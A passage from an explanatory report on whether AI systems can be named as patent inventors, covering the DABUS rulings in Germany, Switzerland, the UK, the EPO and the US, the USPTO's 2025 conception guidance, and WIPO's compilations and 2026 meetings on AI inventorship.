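Finally, on 12 January 2026, Thaler offered his name with no explanation. The Board did not admit this version because he could have filed it much earlier. The chairman of the examining division had twice invited him to make a further request, and he had declined. The Board therefore did not rule on this version, although it acknowledged that such a designation might solve the problem. Just Patent Law (2026) reported that Thaler had already filed another divisional application.

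Thaler had an understandable reason for adding the explanations. He told the Board that falsely claiming to be an inventor is a crime in many jurisdictions, including the United States. But this creates a problem for anyone who shares his view of the facts, because the more fully they describe the machine's role, the less likely the designation is to succeed.

### Whether any human would do

The legal scholar Daria Kim (2025), in *The Illusory Standard of Significant Human Contribution to AI-Assisted Inventions*, criticised the Federal Court of Justice for keeping a contribution test without applying it. The remark about DABUS raised obvious doubts about whether Thaler was the inventor, but the judges allowed it and disregarded its substance. In Kim's view, this comes close to a rule that "any human would do" and could make the designation of inventor a legal fiction. *The Paradox of the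 DABUS Judgment of the German Federal Patent Court* (2022) had already called it odd that the lower court let Thaler be named as inventor although he insisted he had not invented the container.

The German courts' approach has a good procedural defence. The applicant must tell the truth, but the patent office does not normally check inventors' names, whether or not AI played a part. Someone who claims to be the real inventor can sue separately to take over the application and correct the name. Checking only those applicants who mention AI would penalise openness, which is what Thaler complained of in Britain. The German approach also avoids leaving a patentable invention that nobody can patent. *A different perspective on AI inventors and Germany's DABUS decision "paradox"* likewise draws on the wider aims of the patent system to argue that the paradox is only apparent.

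The procedural defence is weaker for Thaler's own application, because a correction depends on a rival coming forward and, on Thaler's account, the only possible rival is a machine that cannot sue. Kim makes the same point about false claims that nobody is likely to contest. She also reads the German decision as encouraging companies to use AI in research, because a person could still obtain the patent even if the system made a very large contribution. Whether that is a benefit depends on whether patents exist mainly to reward inventors or to bring inventions into use.

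### The United States: human conception

In its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, published on 28 November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office told its examiners to ask about conception, the mental part of inventing. Under the guidance, an inventor must have formed a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", and a general goal or research plan is not enough. The idea must be clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experiment. AI systems count as tools, like laboratory equipment or databases, even when they generate ideas.

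The new guidance replaced a February 2024 version built on the Pannu factors, which come from a 1998 Federal Circuit case about joint inventors. Under these factors, each person must contribute significantly to the conception or making of the invention, make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality compared with the whole, and do more than explain what is already well known. In 2024 the USPTO applied the factors even to one person working with an AI system. Holland & Knight (2026) called this misplaced, because the factors compare the contributions of several people. The USPTO now agrees and uses them only when more than one human contributed.

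The practical change may be modest. Rich and Borella (2025) described it as a shift of emphasis after a change of administration, since both versions rest on the same court precedents. Examiners still presume that the named inventors are the true ones.

It remains unclear whether someone who first learns the complete idea from the machine counts as an inventor, because it is debatable whether understanding an idea, even in every detail, amounts to conceiving it. The 2024 guidance had been more explicit that merely owning or overseeing an AI system did not make someone an inventor (IPKat, 2024). For plant patents, the USPTO still requires the inventor to have contributed to creating the plant and to have appreciated that it is unique. A similar requirement for other inventions would be stricter than the Swiss majority view, which focuses on recognising the result.

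### What an applicant would have to write

An applicant with the same container would need to name a human as the inventor in all five places, but what the applicant could say about the AI system would differ from place to place.

| Place | What to write | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A person's name; the applicant may add that this person caused the AI system to generate the invention | A description saying that the AI system created the invention |
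| Switzerland | The name of someone who contributed to the AI process and recognised the result, with evidence if the office has doubts | Relying on ownership of the system alone |
| UK | The name of the person the applicant believes devised the invention, before the deadline | A statement that the system conceived it autonomously |
| EPO | A clear designation of the person, early in the proceedings | Saying that the system "conceived" the invention or identified its novelty |
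| United States | The name of the person who conceived the invention | Listing an AI system, even as a joint inventor |

The inventor named in the first filing affects whether a later US application can claim the benefit of that filing's date. The USPTO requires the two applications to have at least one human inventor in common, so it will refuse a priority claim to a foreign application that names only an AI system. If an international application names both a person and an AI system, the applicant can enter the US national phase by naming only the person. The USPTO's guidance includes no such remedy for an application like Thaler's, which names only DABUS.

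## How WIPO's forums took up AI inventorship

WIPO has discussed AI inventorship in two kinds of forum. The WIPO Conversation, which began in 2019, and its successor, the Global Forum on IP and AI, are open to anyone but cannot make rules. The Standing Committee on the Law of Patents (SCP), where member states discuss patent law, has the authority to work on common rules. Its work on AI inventorship has mostly been collecting and comparing national laws.

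### The WIPO Conversation

The Conversation first met in September 2019, the same month that WIPO received the DABUS application. In December the secretariat published a draft issues paper and invited comments. It considered it fairly clear that AI systems could already generate inventions autonomously, and mentioned patent applications that named an AI system as the inventor. The secretariat asked whether the law should allow or require applicants to name the AI system, or require them to name a human. If a human was necessary, it asked whether the law should explain how to identify that person or leave the choice to private arrangements such as company policy. It also asked who should own these inventions and whether the law should exclude them from patents altogether.

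WIPO received more than 250 submissions and published a revised paper in May 2020. The revision defined AI-generated output as produced without human intervention, and AI-assisted output as produced with material human intervention or direction. These definitions depend on how much people intervene, whereas inventorship in patent law usually depends on who conceived the invention. Someone could do extensive work on an AI system's training data without conceiving what the system produces.

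The Conversation later covered other new technologies and attracted nearly 20,000 participants, according to WIPO's web page for its successor, the *Global Forum on IP and AI*. It also went beyond legal questions, and in 2024 WIPO scheduled a talk by its chief economist, Carsten Fink, on whether there is an economic case for limiting intellectual property to what humans produce, given the effects on incentives, productivity and growth.

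### How the SCP compiles national law

In September 2022, at its thirty-fourth session, the SCP told the secretariat to compile information on how countries deal with AI inventorship in their legislation, court rulings and office practice, and to update it regularly. For each version, the secretariat asks member states and regional patent offices for information, adds material from public sources, and submits a document to the committee. Delegations then discuss it and decide which parts to update next.

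The secretariat sent its first request in December 2022 and presented the compilation, SCP/35/7, in October 2023. Its seven sections covered the technology, the ways people and AI work together, the history of inventorship, treaties, national laws, the DABUS case and theories about patents for AI inventions. In October 2024 the committee ordered an update of the sections on national laws and DABUS. The secretariat sent a second request in January 2025, and the committee discussed the updated document, SCP/37/5, that November. The committee then limited the next update to the DABUS section. The secretariat sent a third request in January 2026 and completed SCP/38/5 on 26 August.

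Governments saw the problem differently in their replies. Finland told WIPO that it regarded AI as a tool of a human inventor, who might be the person operating the system, designing the algorithm or collecting the data. The Russian Federation raised the possibility of applying the rules on joint inventors or employee inventors. Colombia pointed out that an AI system's lack of legal personality does not fit existing law.

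The 2025 update added both legislation and opinions. The WIPO secretariat's presentation of it, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship (Update of SCP/35/7)* (2025), cited a provision in El Salvador's intellectual property law that requires a human inventor. Syria reported that naming an AI system as the inventor would be incompatible with its current law. In Brazil, a 2024 bill proposed treating AI systems as inventors and letting applicants seek patents in their name. The rapporteur of a congressional committee then proposed a substitute text with a different approach. Brazil had not enacted any such proposal when it reported to WIPO.

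According to the presentation, naming the wrong inventor is not normally a separate ground for revoking a patent. The consequences usually depend on whether the applicant was entitled to the patent.

### From human-only to AI-only invention

The compilation describes five ways in which people and AI systems might share the work of inventing.

| Type of invention | Division of work | WIPO's example or comment |
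|---|---|---|
| Human only | One or more people conceive the invention | The ordinary rules on inventorship apply |
| Human, assisted by AI | A person conceives it; AI may identify the problem or check a solution | AI gathers data on existing cancer drugs, and a person devises a better one |
| Joint human and AI | Both contribute substantially to the conception | A new drug compound with fewer side effects |
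| AI, assisted by a human | AI conceives it; a person may identify the problem or run routine experiments | The amount of human help can vary |
| AI only | AI conceives it with no human help, not even a signal to start | "Merely of theoretical interest" for now |

The scale classifies inventions by who conceives them. Setting the problem counts only as assistance, whether a person or an AI system does it. National law does not always use conception as the test. The Swiss and German rulings on Thaler did not require the named inventor to have conceived the invention, so an invention of the fourth type could have a human inventor in either country, even though WIPO labels it an AI invention.

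The scale also does not identify which human should be named. WIPO gives the example of a project in which one person identifies a problem, another designs or trains the model, a third uses it to find a solution, and a fourth analyses and verifies the output. Several of them might be joint inventors, depending on the facts and the patent's claims. Companies will have to decide whom to name even if no country ever accepts a machine as an inventor.

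In the third type, a person would contribute enough to be an inventor, and the AI system would contribute enough to make a human colleague a joint inventor. If the law recognises only the person, the application can proceed, but the patent credits that person with work they did not do alone. WIPO describes this as a possible future situation and does not recommend a rule for it.

### What the secretariat leaves open

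The compilation separates how existing law applies to AI inventions from what the law should be. The secretariat calls both questions "equally important" but concentrates on the first to establish a baseline before any policy debate. It therefore reports that a court required a human inventor without saying whether the court was right or whether legislators should change the rule.

It does summarise the policy arguments. Supporters of AI inventorship say patents would encourage investment in inventive systems. The people who develop and maintain a machine might need an incentive even though the machine does not. Arguments based on natural rights are less common, because they usually treat an idea as an expression of its creator's personality. Shlomit Yanisky Ravid and Xiaoqiong Liu argue that AI systems can be the true inventors but that nobody should own the results. They think being first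 to market, open-source tools and social recognition would be better rewards than patents. If AI systems produced very many inventions, patenting them all could also make later research more expensive, because researchers would have more rights to track and license.

Another objection concerns disclosure, the public benefit that states expect in exchange for a patent. Tabrez Ebrahim argues that AI weakens this exchange because people often do not understand how a system reached its result and may struggle to replicate the process. The secretariat's reply is persuasive for many products, because a patent must explain how to make and use the invention, and a chemist can make a new compound from its description without the AI system that designed it. The objection is stronger when using the invention requires the AI model.

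The secretariat is not entirely neutral. It calls the debate over legal personality for AI the "crux of the whole matter". That is contestable, because a legislature could let applicants name a machine as inventor and give the patent directly to the machine's owner, without giving the machine any rights. Abbott had said his team was asking for something similar.

Its wording has also varied. The compilation uses "allegedly" in describing DABUS's abilities, but a slide in the 2025 presentation stated as fact that "DABUS made two separate inventions". The slide's wording may only have been a shortened version of the longer text, but it asserted something that offices and courts had generally not investigated.

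Readers should also be careful with the academic commentary in the 2026 update. The secretariat writes that commentaries "taken together" suggest the German courts avoided a substantive assessment of inventorship. Both commentaries it cites there are by Daria Kim. Her criticism is serious, but two articles by one scholar do not show that German patent lawyers generally agree with it.

### Policy options and the dispute over fact-finding

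By 2025 the SCP was also hearing about possible reforms. The secretariat had published *Getting the Innovation Ecosystem Ready for AI*, an intellectual property toolkit for policymakers, in 2024. In October 2024 the committee agreed on a programme. In *WIPO*, an article for the Third World Network, a development advocacy organisation, Namboodiri (2024) described the programme as focusing on emerging issues such as AI in patenting, along with technology transfer and access to medicine.

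The resulting expert exchange took place in November 2025. According to WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2025), it covered legal and policy options on AI inventorship and patentability criteria, and drew on the toolkit and the 2023 compilation. Slides from the session, published by WIPO, argued that the treaty language making patents available in all fields of technology should cover AI innovations, and that people could misunderstand these innovations because they are complex. Speakers can take positions at these events without committing the secretariat or the member states to them.

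The committee then asked the secretariat to report on the exchange and summarise the policy options, organise a second exchange with patent practitioners and industry representatives, and update the DABUS section. The instruction for the second exchange did not mention academics or public-interest groups. That could tilt the discussion towards patent applicants, although the committee's observers can represent other interests.

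Member states disagreed on how far this work should go. According to the Chair's summary, "some Member States" wanted the next session's work to be limited to fact-finding and not to lead to harmonisation (common rules) "at this stage". The summary does not name the one state that disagreed or give its reasons, so the objection was not necessarily a call for a treaty on AI inventorship. The passage applied to all of the committee's work, which also includes patents and health, exceptions to patent rights and technology transfer. It left the committee's mandate unchanged, so members could take up common rules later.

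Fact-finding lets countries learn from each other's rulings without first agreeing on what patents are for, and wait to see whether naming disputes become common before changing their laws. The secretariat has observed that DABUS is still the only concrete case of an AI system being claimed as an inventor, which supports some caution. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a non-profit that follows intellectual property policy, called the SCP's information sessions informative in *WIPO General Assembly 2025* (2025). It contrasted the SCP, which focuses on sharing information, with WIPO's copyright committee, which it said was "struggling with norm setting".

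Applicants can learn about conflicting rules from a compilation, but it cannot resolve them. The EPO, for example, refused the wording about DABUS that the German courts had accepted. The committee has also met only about once a year, with AI inventorship as one item on a long agenda. Meanwhile, national governments have carried out their own inquiries. The UK consulted on patents for AI-devised inventions, and the USPTO asked for public comments in 2023 and held listening sessions with hypothetical cases.

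### Whether AI can invent autonomously

The 2026 document still says it is "generally believed" that AI systems cannot autonomously create inventions. The secretariat cites no source for this belief, and its 2019 draft issues paper had suggested the opposite. The statement is in the section on theories, which the committee did not ask the secretariat to revise in either update, so it is better evidence of opinion in 2023 than of what AI could do in 2026.

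More recent reporting puts the statement in doubt. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) described AI agents as active participants in drug discovery, chip design, materials research and software architecture, and said they generate patentable output. This general description from a trade publication does not establish who conceived any particular invention, because an agent can do most of the work on a project and still be assisting a person who had the inventive idea.

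AI systems have recently proved original and difficult results in mathematics, but these proofs do not settle the matter either, because a theorem is not a patentable invention. The European Patent Convention, for example, excludes mathematical methods as such from patentability. Better evidence would be a detailed record of how a new product or process was developed, including what the researchers asked for, what the system proposed and who first had the complete idea.

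Whether the belief is true also depends on what "autonomously" means. If it excludes even a human signal to start, as in the last step of WIPO's scale, the belief may remain true however capable AI becomes, because people will usually start the system and give it some purpose. But the legal problem can arise at much lower levels of autonomy. If a researcher asks an AI system for a better battery material and the system conceives one, the researcher may have no claim to be the inventor under a law that requires human conception.

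### The meetings of November 2026

WIPO's *Draft Agenda* (2026) scheduled the SCP's thirty-eighth session for 2 to 6 November. It listed the updated DABUS section, the report on the earlier expert exchange with its summary of policy options, the second exchange, and a study of how countries determine inventorship in cross-border research. It contained no draft rule on AI inventorship.

The first Global Forum on IP and AI followed on 9 and 10 November in Geneva. WIPO created it as an annual event, with inventorship and authorship among its core subjects. WIPO said beforehand that the Forum would not set norms and that decisions would remain with the standing committees.

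*首届知识产权和人工智能全球论坛聚焦治理新挑战* (Wang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, described the Forum's opening speech by WIPO's Director General, Daren Tang. Tang asked what intellectual property should protect and encourage in the age of AI, how quickly the system should adapt, and how licensing and payment could work between creators, AI developers and the public. He wanted human creativity to remain valued, but that aim does not determine who should be named as the inventor on a patent, since Abbott had also defended naming machines as a way to protect the credit due to human inventors.

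According to Wang, participants generally thought that AI challenged the concepts of author and inventor, and that the intellectual property system needed a new balance between incentives, competition, access and the public interest. The report mentions no agreement on whether an inventor must be human.
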